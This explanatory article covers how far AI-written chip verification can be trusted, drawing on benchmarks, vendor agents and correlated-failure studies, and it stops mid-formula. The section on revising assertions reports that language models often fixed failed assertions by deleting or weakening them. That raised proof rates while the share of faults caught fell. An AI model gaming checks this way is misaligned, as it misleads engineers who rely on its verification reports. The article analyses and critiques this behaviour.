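# Trusting AI-written verification of the chips that run AI

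## How a chip design is verified, and which parts AI now writes

Engineers describe a digital chip's behaviour in a hardware language such as Verilog, software turns that description into a design of transistors and wires, and a factory makes it in silicon. Engineers can't rewrite the finished circuit the way programmers patch an app, so they try to find mistakes before manufacture. This work, called design verification, means establishing that a design does what its specification demands. Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all of the designs and checks. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write a growing share of both, and makers of AI processors are among the leading customers for these tools.

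Someone deciding whether to trust a chip used to rely on the judgement of the people who wrote the checks. Part of that judgement now comes from a model, so how far a passed verification can be trusted depends partly on how much of the model's contribution an outsider can confirm by other means.

### From specification to tapeout

Chip design starts with a specification, which states what the chip must do and is the standard for judging every later step. Designers turn it into register-transfer level (RTL) code, the chip's source code. A register is a small store that holds a value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, and RTL describes how data moves between registers on each clock cycle. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the flow as a series of increasingly concrete versions of the same chip. Logic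 synthesis automatically translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Physical design then gives every gate a place on the silicon and routes the wires. After a final round of checks, the finished design is released for manufacture, a step called tapeout. An error found after tapeout can force a respin, in which a corrected version has to be manufactured, which is expensive and slow.

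Each stage has its own checks. Some are physical and test whether signals arrive in time or whether the layout matches the circuit. Functional checks, which test whether the logic does the right thing, matter most here, and engineers run most of them on the RTL.

The specification of almost any chip could include the rule that every request must be answered within four clock cycles. For example, a processor core might request a piece of data, and the memory that holds it would answer. The rule appears in three forms over the course of a project.

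- In the specification it is the sentence itself: "Every request is answered within four clock cycles."
- As a test it is a small program. Send a request to a simulated copy of the design, count the ticks, and report a failure if no answer has come by the fourth.
- As an assertion it is a standing rule with no scenario attached. At every tick, except while the chip is resetting, if the request signal is on, then the answer signal must come on at one of the next four ticks.

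The sentence leaves open whether the tick on which the request arrives counts as the first of the four, what happens to a request that arrives just before a reset, and what happens when two requests arrive on successive ticks. In the last case, most readers would expect two answers, but a single answer one tick after the second request satisfies the assertion above for both. Anyone who writes the test, the assertion or the RTL settles these points, often without noticing.

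### Simulation and the testbench

Most functional verification is simulation, in which a program imitates the RTL tick by tick. A surrounding program, the testbench, feeds it inputs and checks the outputs. One part of the testbench generates the inputs, called stimulus, and another monitors the signals that come back. Engineers can script the stimulus by hand (directed tests) or let the tool choose legal inputs at random (constrained-random tests).

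To judge those signals, the testbench uses a reference model, a separate program that predicts the correct outputs for given inputs. If an earlier request stored the number 7 at some address, the model predicts that a read of that address returns 7. The scoreboard compares each prediction with the design's actual output and flags any difference. Large teams build these parts with a common framework, the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), so that they can reuse them across projects.

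When a team changes the design, it re-runs the whole collection of tests, called the regression. The design must pass the regression before tapeout. According to Electronic Specifier's *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer*, thousands of engineers at Nvidia use billions of compute hours a year to run millions of tests.

No regression can try everything, so engineers measure coverage, the share of the design or of its intended behaviour that the tests have exercised. Line coverage tracks which lines of RTL ran, branch coverage which alternatives the logic took, condition coverage which outcomes individual conditions produced, and toggle coverage which signals switched between 0 and 1. For functional coverage, engineers list the situations they care about, such as a request arriving while the buffer is full, and a tool records which ones occurred. All of these metrics describe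 the stimulus, so a testbench with an empty scoreboard could reach full line coverage and pass every test without checking any outputs. Zheng and colleagues note that no single metric can establish that verification is complete.

### Formal verification

Simulation tests only the cases that someone chose or a random generator produced. In formal verification, a tool tries to prove mathematically that an assertion about the RTL holds in every state the design can reach. If the assertion does not hold, the tool produces a counterexample, which for the four-cycle rule would be an exact sequence of inputs after which the answer comes on the fifth cycle or never. A related technique, equivalence checking, proves that two versions of a design behave the same way, for instance that the netlist still does what the RTL did.

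Chip designs are hard to verify because they have so many possible states. A design with *n* bits of storage has up to 2ⁿ states, so a hundred bits allow about 10³⁰. Doubling the storage squares the number, since 2²ⁿ = (2ⁿ)². Matt Graham, who directs verification software products at the tool vendor Cadence, made the same point to SiliconANGLE (2026) when he explained why verification has become the bottleneck of chip design. Formal tools can avoid checking every state individually, but they still run out of time or memory on large designs. Simulation therefore remains the dominant method, and engineers use formal proof for corner cases that tests are unlikely to hit.

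A simulator can check an assertion during a test, and a formal tool can try to prove it. Engineers usually write assertions in SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog. The hard part is finding the requirement in prose, tables and timing diagrams, matching it to the right signals, and getting the timing exact to the cycle. LLMs do this sort of reading and translating quickly, which is why so much research has gone into having them write assertions.

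### How much of a project this takes

Zheng and colleagues cite the 2024 edition of Wilson Research Group's long-running industry survey, in which projects at their peak averaged more than 14 verification engineers and about 12 design engineers. The design engineers also spent about half their time on verification. Zheng and colleagues repeat an older estimate that verification takes 60–70% of development cost and schedule. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, run with Wilson among 604 participants, found a somewhat lower share, with verification taking roughly half of project time. Most projects in that study were behind schedule.

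In the same survey, only 5% of those working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, meaning the design needed no respin before production. The 2024 figure was 14.4%, which Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) had described as the lowest in two decades.

The drop rests on few responses. At most 320 of the 604 participants work on such chips, so 5% is at most sixteen people. Makers of processors and AI accelerators, whose designs are among the hardest, were especially well represented, and Siemens also sells verification tools. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Harry Foster, the company's chief verification scientist, warns against any single explanation and points to firmware, security, power and timing problems as well as ordinary logic errors. The data don't show whether AI-written checks contributed. The survey does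 support the conclusion that respins are now normal and that chips have often needed one despite passing the pre-manufacture checks.

### What AI does in late 2026

Verification takes half the schedule, which makes it an obvious target for automation. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* gives the first adoption figures from the same 604 participants. It reports that 82.8% use AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated across the flow. They use it mostly for debugging, generating tests and testbenches, and analysing coverage. The main obstacles are fit with existing tools, data quality, and trust or explainability, rather than cost. The survey counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI, so the 82.8% figure does not measure how many participants use language models to write their checks.

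Chip designers buy most of their software from three electronic design automation (EDA) vendors, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. These vendors are now selling or preparing agents, which are LLM-based systems that plan a task, run tools, read the results and try again. All three use the word "autonomous" or something close to it, but they don't mean the same thing by it.

*Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) describes a Synopsys agent meant to run the whole verification loop. It derives verification goals from the specification and the design, then directs specialised agents from the test plan through to coverage and debugging. In July customers were still evaluating these workflows, and Synopsys (2026) planned to make them available in the second half of the year. By September the workflows were part of a platform called Autopilot, with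 seven specialised agents and general availability due by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). On 30 September Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI on a specialised model called GPT-Synopsys, which will operate EDA tools, according to *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026).

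Cadence bought the startup ChipStack in November 2025 and, according to I-Connect007, launched a first product in February 2026. Graham described it to SiliconANGLE as a group of agents for design, verification, integration and debugging, intended to work like a junior engineer. By June Cadence was calling it a "Level 5" autonomous engineer, a label that echoes the scale for self-driving cars. According to Electronic Specifier's report of the announcement, the new ability was running simulations in automated workflows.

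Siemens makes the narrowest claim of the three. Its agents continually check their decisions against conventional engines that calculate the physics of the circuit. Its main result is for characterising libraries of standard circuit cells, a much narrower task than verifying a whole processor. Burke, whose firm Futurum does advisory work for companies in this industry, thinks Siemens's approach is the most credible answer so far to engineers who regard autonomy levels as marketing.

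Synopsys advertises validated RTL up to 50 times faster, with 20% more coverage, and Cadence advertises a speed-up of more than 40 times. These are the vendors' own numbers, and Burke is still waiting for audited baselines and named customers to support the 50-fold claim. A more basic problem is that none of these figures counts the errors that got through. A team reaches "validated" RTL when its checks pass, so the speed-up measures how much sooner that happens, while coverage measures how much of the design the tests exercised.

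*The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) notes that the agents, though different, all rely on older tools to check their work. An agent may write a test or an assertion, but a conventional simulator such as Synopsys's VCS runs the test, and a formal engine such as Cadence's Jasper proves or refutes the assertion. These tools are deterministic, so the same design and the same check give the same verdict every time, whether a person or an LLM wrote them.

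This safeguard is limited. The verdict shows whether the design satisfies the check, but not whether the check matches the specification, which is written in prose that the simulator never reads. If an agent writes "five" where the specification has "four", Jasper will prove the five-cycle rule. Zheng and colleagues also conclude from the research literature that an assertion or test may not capture the design's intent even if a tool accepts it. Language models have taken over the step of turning prose into checks, where the older tools help least.

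Chipmakers already use AI to develop the chips that run AI. Synopsys (2026) said in a 27 July release that AMD uses two of its agent workflows, and that early results from the debugging workflow show cycle times up to 40% shorter. Burke, more cautiously, describes AMD as evaluating them for its next generation of products. Nvidia plans for each of its engineers to use ChipStack agents to run hundreds of simulations. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) shows that Nvidia's next graphics processors also depend on conventional tools. The company now runs two of these, Jasper and VCS, on its own processors and reports that both run 1.5 times as fast there. In these accounts, AI speeds up the testing and debugging of AI processors, but people still take part, and none describes an agent verifying an AI chip alone.

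### How well agents do the work

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia and ChipAgents, a startup that sells agents for designing and verifying chips, released a benchmark for AI chip design. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. In Wallstreetcn's *英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*, a Chinese summary of that story, ChipAgents' chief executive, William Wang, attributes the low score to tasks that span the complete chip design flow, whereas earlier benchmarks covered only parts of it. The score therefore doesn't show how well agents do at verification alone. The publishers also have a stake in the field. ChipAgents has raised about $134 million, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*, and Wang did not say whether Nvidia is an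 investor or a customer.

In January 2025 ChipAgents (2025) reported solving 152 of the 156 tasks, or 97.4%, in an older Nvidia benchmark called VerilogEval, where a model writes a short piece of RTL from a description. Later that year Nvidia researchers published a harder benchmark in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They had about 35 hardware engineers write new problems and kept 783 of them. The best model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 34% of the code-writing tasks, and it did far better at writing designs than at checking them. On single-turn problems it passed 48% of the tasks that asked for RTL from a specification, 25% of those for test stimulus, 19% of those for assertions and 6% of those for checkers, the part of a testbench that decides whether an output is right. No model passed more than 11% of the checker tasks, and the generated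 testbench was often not valid code.

Those models are old now, and newer ones fail in different ways. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave current agents 95 complete verification assignments. Each agent received a specification and a list of the design's inputs and outputs, could run simulations against the hidden design, and had to deliver a test plan and a full UVM testbench. To succeed, the testbench had to compile, accept the correct design, reach 90% on each of four coverage measures, and detect all ten errors that experts had planted in altered copies of the design. Its reference model also had to predict the correct design's outputs without a mismatch.

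The strongest combination, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the Codex agent, succeeded on 20 of the 95 tasks (21.05%), taking about 16 minutes per task on average. Its testbenches compiled on all 95 tasks and accepted the correct design on 90. On average they caught 86% of the planted errors, but they caught all ten on only 56% of the tasks. The standard is strict, since one wrong prediction fails a submission, and an agent that finds 86% of planted errors that quickly is clearly useful to an engineer who reviews its work. The comparison with 2025 is less reassuring for someone who relies on the result without such a review, because a testbench that doesn't compile has obviously failed, while one that compiles, runs and passes a correct design gives no outward sign of whether it catches ten errors or six.

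Agents that take a design through to physical layout do no better. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 24 digital and 9 analog tasks and found that 25.0% of the final digital submissions met the functional and physical requirements. That figure is an average across all six agents, so the best one may have done better. Wong lists trouble repairing faults that the agents had already diagnosed as one of the causes of failure.

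### Three ways a pass can mislead

The most common problem is probably weak checks. Suppose a testbench for the four-cycle rule always waits for one answer before it sends the next request. The tests may well execute every line of the RTL, and the regression passes, but a design that loses the second of two back-to-back requests then goes to the factory. Qian and colleagues' best agent met all four coverage thresholds on 35 tasks, but on ten of those its testbench missed at least one planted error. Checks can also be missing between the parts of a system, where no team thought to write one. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* raises concerns about products that fail after coverage has closed and formal properties have passed, because hardware, firmware and workload interact in ways that appear only in the finished chip.

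A different failure occurs when the checks share the design's error. Suppose the RTL's author starts counting one tick late, so the chip may answer on the fifth tick. If the same model, or one with similar habits, writes the reference model from the same misreading of the specification, both will contain the mistake and the scoreboard will find no difference. More tests of the same kind will not help. The risk is greater when the author of the checks can see the RTL and copy its interpretation, and the Synopsys agent works from the design as well as the specification. In *DVBench*, the design was hidden and correct, so the agents had no error to copy from it, but a related problem appeared. Of the best agent's 90 testbenches that accepted the correct design, 26 contained a reference model that made wrong predictions when the researchers supplied their own inputs. The agent had written both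 the tests and the model, and a simplification shared by both can go unnoticed until someone else chooses the inputs.

Someone may also have tampered with the design. A chip with a hardware trojan, a deliberate malicious change that stays inactive until some condition occurs, can still obey the four-cycle rule in every ordinary test. An attacker can also tamper with the checks or the tools that run them. Extra tests or a second, independent author improve the odds of finding accidental problems such as weak checks and shared errors. But an attacker who knows the checks can work around them, so passing every regression test is much weaker evidence against sabotage than against an honest mistake.

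## Measuring whether generated assertions and tests catch errors

An engineer has to test a check to know how strong it is, for example by adding a bug to the design to see whether the check catches it. Researchers now do this with LLM-written assertions and testbenches, and their results are a good guide to how much to trust a reported pass rate.

### Six questions about an assertion

An assertion has to compile before a tool can use it. Compilation failures waste time, but they don't mislead anyone, because no one would mistake an error message for a proof.

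The second measure is whether the assertion holds. Proving this shows only that the assertion agrees with the RTL, including any faults in it. In *HierSVA*, a benchmark for LLM-written assertions, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that most earlier benchmarks used only these two measures.

A proof can also be vacuous, which means that it succeeds only because the assertion's precondition never occurs. In SystemVerilog the core of the four-cycle rule is one line, with `req` for the request signal and `ack` for the answer signal:

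```
req |-> ##[1:4] ack
```

The precondition stands to the left of the arrow. Now suppose a model adds to it:

```
req && resetting |-> ##[1:4] ack
```

If the design keeps its request signal off during a reset, the left side is never true. The tool proves the assertion, and would prove it just as easily for a memory that never answers at all. VC Formal, the Synopsys tool that Nie and colleagues used, labels such a proof vacuous, but it looks only for preconditions that can't occur. It would raise no objection to this one:

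```
req |-> ##[1:4] (ack || !ack)
```

Requests occur, so the proof isn't vacuous by the tool's definition, but the right side of the assertion only requires the answer signal to be on or off.

Mutation testing exposes empty assertions of this kind. A tool makes one small change to the design, such as swapping an operator, fixing a wire at 0, forcing a condition to be true or deleting an assignment, and then checks the assertions again. It counts the fault as caught if at least one assertion that held on the original design fails on the altered one. For example, if the tool lets the memory answer one cycle late, the real four-cycle rule fails but the empty version still passes. The score is the number of faults caught divided by the number of eligible faults. Someone has to decide which faults are eligible, because some changes don't affect the design's behaviour and others are beyond what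 an assertion can express. Zheng and colleagues add that easy or artificial faults inflate the score.

Formal core coverage measures how much of the design a set of proofs depends on. Each assertion has a cone of influence, which is everything in the design that could affect whether it holds. The formal core is the smaller part that the proof depends on, and anything outside it could change without invalidating the proof. The tool combines the assertions' cores and reports the total as a share of the design. A proof of the four-cycle rule depends on the logic that receives requests and times answers, but not on the stored data, so a memory that returns the wrong number on time passes. If coverage is low, the proofs establish nothing about large parts of the design. The rules can still be wrong when coverage is high, because a five-cycle rule can have the same core as a four-cycle one.

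The hardest thing to measure is whether the assertion follows the specification. Zheng and colleagues conclude that none of the other measures establishes this directly, even when they are combined, as in the newer AssertLLM2 benchmark. One substitute, used in the earlier FVEval benchmark, is to have a formal tool compare the generated assertion with a reference and give partial credit if one implies the other. A five-cycle rule would earn partial credit against the four-cycle rule, because any design that answers within four cycles also answers within five. Another substitute is to give the model a correct specification and a faulty design and see which of them its assertions match.

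### How twelve models scored

Nie and colleagues applied all six measures to assertions that twelve models wrote for 342 modules from BaseJump STL, an open-source library of memories, queues, caches and on-chip network parts used in several manufactured chips. Each model had one attempt per module. It received the RTL, with a note that the code had been validated in silicon and that it should assume there were no bugs, and returned a complete file of assertions for VC Formal to check. All twelve models date from before June 2026, so current ones may well score higher.

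On average, 67.1% of the modules got an assertion file that compiled. The tool proved 82.1% of the assertions in those files non-vacuously, found 2.7% vacuous, and refuted or couldn't settle the rest. The same files caught 70.2% of the eligible inserted faults, and their proofs depended on only 36.2% of the design.

| Model | Modules compiling (%) | Assertions proved (%) | Faults caught (%) | Formal core coverage (%) | Assertions per module |
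|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 73.4 | 95.2 | 70.4 | 37.7 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1 | 90.3 | 74.7 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 70.5 | 34.7 | 10.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64.4 | 86.2 | 89.0 | 53.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0 | 77.9 | 56.7 | 14.5 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.9 | 76.8 | 84.5 | 51.4 | 22.0 |
| Mean of all twelve | 67.1 | 82.1 | 70.2 | 36.2 | – |

The proof rate is a poor guide to the other columns. Qwen 3.6 Max wrote the most assertions and had the highest share proved, yet it caught fewer faults than GPT-5.5, whose proof rate was the third lowest of the twelve. Kimi K2.6 caught the most faults with about a quarter as many assertions per module as Qwen. The proof rate also depends on how it is averaged. GPT-5.5's rate was 90.9% when averaged across modules but 76.8% when all its assertions were pooled, because a minority of modules had many failed assertions.

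Better assertions were possible for all of these modules. To build the benchmark, Nie and colleagues ran LLMs in a loop with the formal tool until the assertions caught every eligible fault and the formal core included the whole design. They dropped the modules where the loop failed. They also checked by hand which faults to exclude as undetectable, and they call this manual check their main limitation.

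The 70.2% probably overstates the share of errors that the models' assertions would catch across a whole design. A change outside the formal core can't break a proof, so the faults that the assertions caught should all lie inside it. If the core is about a third of the design but holds 70% of the eligible faults, those faults must be concentrated in the parts that the proofs already depend on.

Coverage also falls steeply towards the top of the design. Chip designs nest small modules inside larger ones, and the benchmark gives each module a depth from 0, for those that contain no others, up to 9. Average formal core coverage was 75.5% at depth 0, 48.6% at depth 3, 26.0% at depth 5, 14.0% at depth 7 and 5.9% at depth 8. The depth 8 figure means little by itself because it rests on two modules, but there are ten at depth 7, and the decline up to that depth is clear. The proof rate also fell,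 but it recovered near the top. Averaging the twelve models' figures in Nie and colleagues' results gives about 85% of assertions proved at depth 0, 66% at depth 6 and 82% at depth 7.

In an extreme case, the tool proved 96.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's assertions at depth 7, but the proofs depended on only 5.4% of the design. Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar result on the library's cache modules, with 95.4% proved, 41.1% of faults caught and 7.1% core coverage. Someone who saw only the proof rates would rank these among the best-verified parts of the library. Higher modules do much of the connecting between other modules, so low coverage there can leave errors in how the parts of a chip interact undetected.

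### Assertions written from a faulty design

The main experiment used RTL that was almost certainly correct, so it couldn't show what a model does when the RTL and the specification disagree. To test this, Nie and colleagues prepared 28 pairs of a correct and a faulty module. Seven faults were real ones from the library's history, and an LLM that was not among those tested created the other 21. Senior verification engineers reviewed each pair and a written specification of the correct behaviour. The models received the specification and the faulty module. Their instructions stated several times that the specification takes precedence and that the goal is an assertion that fails on the faulty RTL.

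One of the real bugs was in a network repeater, which should take in data on one side and send it out on the other. The faulty version sent data back out of the side it came from. This version still satisfies a rule that no data may be lost, because all the data comes out again. The model GLM 5.1 wrote eight assertions that count the data in transit and require it to appear on the opposite side. The tool proved all eight on the correct repeater and refuted six on the faulty one.

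Testing 12 models on 28 pairs of correct and faulty versions produced 336 sets of assertions, of which 211 ran on both versions. A set raises an alarm if any of its assertions fails, which is right on the faulty version and a false alarm on the correct one.

- On the faulty versions, 184 sets raised an alarm (true positives) and 27 did not (false negatives).
- On the correct versions, 122 sets raised an alarm (false positives) and 89 did not (true negatives).

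Recall is the share of faulty designs that drew an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that were right:

recall = 184 / (184 + 27) = 0.87

precision = 184 / (184 + 122) = 0.60

A recall of 0.87 isn't enough to show that the assertions are useful, because an assertion that always fails would have a recall of 1. It would flag all 211 faulty designs and all 211 correct ones, for a precision of 0.5, and the generated assertions' precision of 0.60 is not far above that. On the correct designs, 58% of the assertion sets (122 of 211) raised a false alarm, and in a real project an engineer would have to investigate each one. GPT-5.5 had the best precision, 0.72.

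The recall is also inflated because it counts any failed assertion as catching the bug, even a wrong one that fails on both versions of the design. A project needs a set of assertions that fails on the faulty design and holds on the correct one, which Nie and colleagues call "Spec-Aligned". The four totals give only a range for the number of such sets. 89 sets held on the correct design, and at most 27 of those missed the bug, so between 62 and 89 of the 211 sets (29% to 42%) met both conditions.

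The assertion sets that hold on both the correct and the faulty version form a class called "Mirror-RTL". Suppose the specification requires an answer within four cycles and the faulty RTL takes five. If a model reads the RTL and writes "within five", both versions satisfy the assertion, so it is proven even though the bug remains. At most 27 of the 211 sets (13%) can belong to this class.

The result alone can't establish that the model copied the design, although the name of the class suggests it did. A set with no assertion about timing would fall in the same class without any copying. Conversely, a model that copied the faulty design exactly would have asserted that the answer comes on the fifth tick and no other. That assertion fails on the correct version, and Nie and colleagues class every set with such a failure as "Broken". The models had also been warned about bugs in the RTL, and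 they could easily copy more often when the prompt describes the RTL as validated.

### When a model revises its assertions

Most practical systems run the formal tool, then return its report to the model for revision. If the report contains a counterexample to the four-cycle rule, in which the answer comes on the fifth cycle, the model can report a bug in the design, loosen the rule to five cycles or delete it. Loosening the rule is correct if the model misread the specification, but it hides a bug if the design is at fault. The tool can't distinguish these cases, and loosening raises the proof rate in both.

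Nie and colleagues gave five of the models up to seven rounds of feedback on 40 modules. They told each model to revise its assertions until all of them passed non-vacuously, unless it had found a bug in the design, and listed inserted faults that the assertions had missed. On average, the share of assertions proved was 21.1 percentage points higher than in separate single attempts on the same modules, the share of faults caught was 10.6 points higher, and formal core coverage was 13.2 points higher.

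The proof rate typically improved within the first two rounds. The other two measures rose and fell because models tended to fix a failed assertion by deleting or weakening it, which sometimes removed the part that caught faults. The assertions they later added to regain coverage often failed too. Between the first round of feedback and the final round, the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's assertions that the tool proved rose from 73.9% to 92.3%, but the share of faults they caught fell from 86.0% to 59.7%, even though the share of modules that compiled barely changed.

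The effect of feedback on fault detection is less certain than the averages suggest. When the final results are compared with the first attempt inside the loop instead of the separate single attempt, the five models' average share of faults caught falls from about 72% to 64%, while the proof rate rises from 67% to 90%. Neither starting point involves feedback, but their scores differ greatly for some models. GPT-5-mini caught 35.6% of faults in one and 95.1% in the other, with only about half of its modules compiling each time. With so few modules, the score depends heavily on which ones happen to compile. The rise in proof rates is solid, but the fault detection results are too noisy to show whether the final assertions were better than the first ones.

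Zheng and colleagues see the same danger in systems that generate many candidate assertions and search for the best. If the search selects candidates by their success with the formal tool, it can favour assertions that are easy to prove because they barely constrain the design. A reviewer can guard against this by keeping every refuted assertion, asking for a reason before anyone deletes or loosens one, and running mutation tests on the final version.

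### Judging a testbench

A testbench can fail in more ways than an assertion because it has to produce the inputs as well as judge the outputs. In *AutoBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the LLM writes a Verilog driver that feeds inputs to the design and a checker that predicts the outputs and compares them with the actual ones. The checker is in Python, which LLMs write more reliably than hardware languages. The system grades each testbench on whether it runs, whether it works on a correct design, and whether it gives the right verdict on mutated designs. A testbench with an empty scoreboard would fail only at the third level, because it never reports an error.

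*AutoBench* reports that its method had a pass rate 57% higher than that of an LLM asked to write the whole testbench directly. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026) gives AutoBench's overall pass rate as 52.18%, which implies that direct generation succeeded about a third of the time.

Two successors check the testbench itself for mistakes. CorrectBench has an LLM write a batch of imperfect designs from the same specification and runs the testbench on all of them. If most of the designs fail in the same scenario, the error is more likely to be in the testbench, and the LLM revises that part. This raised the pass rate to 70.13%. The method is a kind of majority vote, so it fails if most of the designs contain the same misreading of the specification as the testbench. ConfiBench leaves out the scenarios in which the testbench is most likely to be wrong and combines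 several testbenches to make up for the lost coverage. Its pass rate reached 72.22%, but Xu and colleagues still consider unusual cases and full coverage unsolved.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the best agent in *DVBench* caught most of the planted errors on harder assignments. But two more recent papers help explain how generated testbenches miss errors.

Wan, Wong and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 and earlier on *FIXME*, a benchmark of 747 verification tasks. None of the generated testbenches reached 50% line or toggle coverage. In a more useful experiment, the researchers checked LLM-written reference models with both the original projects' testbenches and versions that human experts had improved. The original testbenches missed roughly 30% of the errors. With the improved tests, the share of GPT-4.1's reference models that passed dropped by about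 27%, although the code was the same. Pass rates therefore depend on the strength of the tests, so two vendors' figures are comparable only if they used comparable tests.

*Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared testbenches written by an LLM with testbenches that an ordinary program assembles from templates. For each of the 156 problems in VerilogEval, an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote about ten correct and ten faulty designs, 3,046 in all. The LLM's testbenches followed ConfiBench's approach, with up to five rounds of revision. Both kinds of testbench classified 2,734 designs (89.8%) correctly and 49 incorrectly. Of the other 263, the template-based testbenches classified 236 correctly and the LLM's classified 27 correctly.

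In 193 of those 236 cases, the LLM's testbench had passed a faulty design. About half of the 3,046 designs were faulty, so the LLM's testbenches missed at least one in eight of the faulty designs, even though they ran 94% of the lines of code on average. In a real regression, each of these would be a scoreboard escape, an error that passes every test although the design violates its specification.

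The comparison isn't quite fair to the LLM. The template-based method needs a known correct design as a reference, while ConfiBench was made for the usual situation in which nobody has one yet, so the LLM has to write the reference too. Huang and colleagues explain that this weakens the result because a mismatch could come from an error in either the design or the reference, whereas with a trusted reference it always means the design is wrong. GPT-OSS-120B is also well behind the best current models, so the one-in-eight figure doesn't predict how they would perform.

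Some of the misses come from how the testbench is built, and a better model wouldn't necessarily fix them. The checkers in AutoBench and its successors read the outputs once per clock tick, so they can miss errors in circuits whose outputs change within a tick, as soon as an input changes. Random inputs can also leave parts of a circuit untested. Huang and colleagues tested a circuit that responds only to one sequence of 15 bits. Any given run of 15 random bits has a 1 in 32,768 (2¹⁵) chance of matching it, and their random tests never reached the last four of the circuit's 15 states. A version of the tests that identified the circuit's states and used inputs selected to reach each one covered every transition between them.

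Human-written tests have faults as well. Huang and colleagues noticed that VerilogEval's own testbenches sometimes rejected designs that were correct on inspection. The testbenches changed the inputs and checked the outputs on the same clock edge, in no fixed order, so they could compare a design with an outdated reference output. Adding a delay of one time unit fixed the problem. Faulty testbenches may therefore have caused some of the failures in older VerilogEval results, perhaps including ChipAgents'.

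## Keeping the tests independent of the design

A mutation score measures how well tests catch faults that a tool has inserted. The tool doesn't base those faults on how people misread the specification, so tests can score well and still miss errors that come from misreading it. They will miss such an error if the test writer and the designer misread the specification in the same way.

### One misreading in two places

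Suppose a specification says that a memory must answer "within four clock cycles", and its writers meant that a request arriving on tick 0 must be answered by tick 4. A model writing the RTL misreads this as four cycles after the memory has stored the request, which takes one tick, so the slowest answers come on tick 5. When the same model writes the test, it repeats the misreading, and the test waits one tick for the memory to store the request and then allows four more. The test exercises the slowest case but still passes, because it accepts an answer on tick 5.

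A test author with the right reading would catch the error, because tick 5 is too late. An author with a different wrong reading would probably catch it too. A test that requires an answer by tick 3 will fail, and the engineer who investigates will find that the test and the design use different readings of the rule and go back to the specification. The error stays hidden only if the test is wrong in the same direction as the design.

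The chance of missing an error is the product of two probabilities, where the bar means "given that":

P(missed error) = P(design wrong) × P(test misses it | design wrong)

If the test's mistakes are independent of the design's, the second factor is the test's ordinary miss rate. Suppose both factors are 10%, an invented figure. Then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so 1% of designs pass with an error. If shared misreadings raise the second factor to 50%, then 5% of designs pass with an error. A model that makes half as many design errors would lower this only to 2.5% if its tests still shared half of those errors.

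The general name for this problem is correlated failure, meaning that two authors or tools fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers ran into correlated failure long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter takes the majority output. Some supporters also proposed using it to test programs with little effort, by running two versions on many inputs and treating outputs as correct whenever they matched. A scoreboard does much the same when it compares a design with a reference model.

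Both uses assume that separate authors make separate mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this directly. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of an older, heavily tested program.

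Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, about 126 of the million inputs would have made more than one program fail. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. The statistical test gave a z value of 100.51, where a value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

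About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points. If the points lie on a line, that angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of the two values. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for any of the shared faults, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. A clear specification doesn't guarantee independence, because people also find the same parts of a problem hard.

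Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one program. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it.

### Language models fail together too

Language models make extra versions of a program almost free, which has revived interest in the idea. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues repeated the test with twelve models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Each model wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, similar to Knight and Leveson's acceptance test, and compared the failures of the rest.

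Suppose solution *i* fails F_i of a problem's T tests and solution *j* fails F_j. If the failures are independent, the expected number of tests that both fail is

E = F_i × F_j / T

The Z score measures how far the observed number of shared failures, O, lies above this, in standard deviations:

Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F_i F_j (T − F_i)(T − F_j) / (T²(T − 1))

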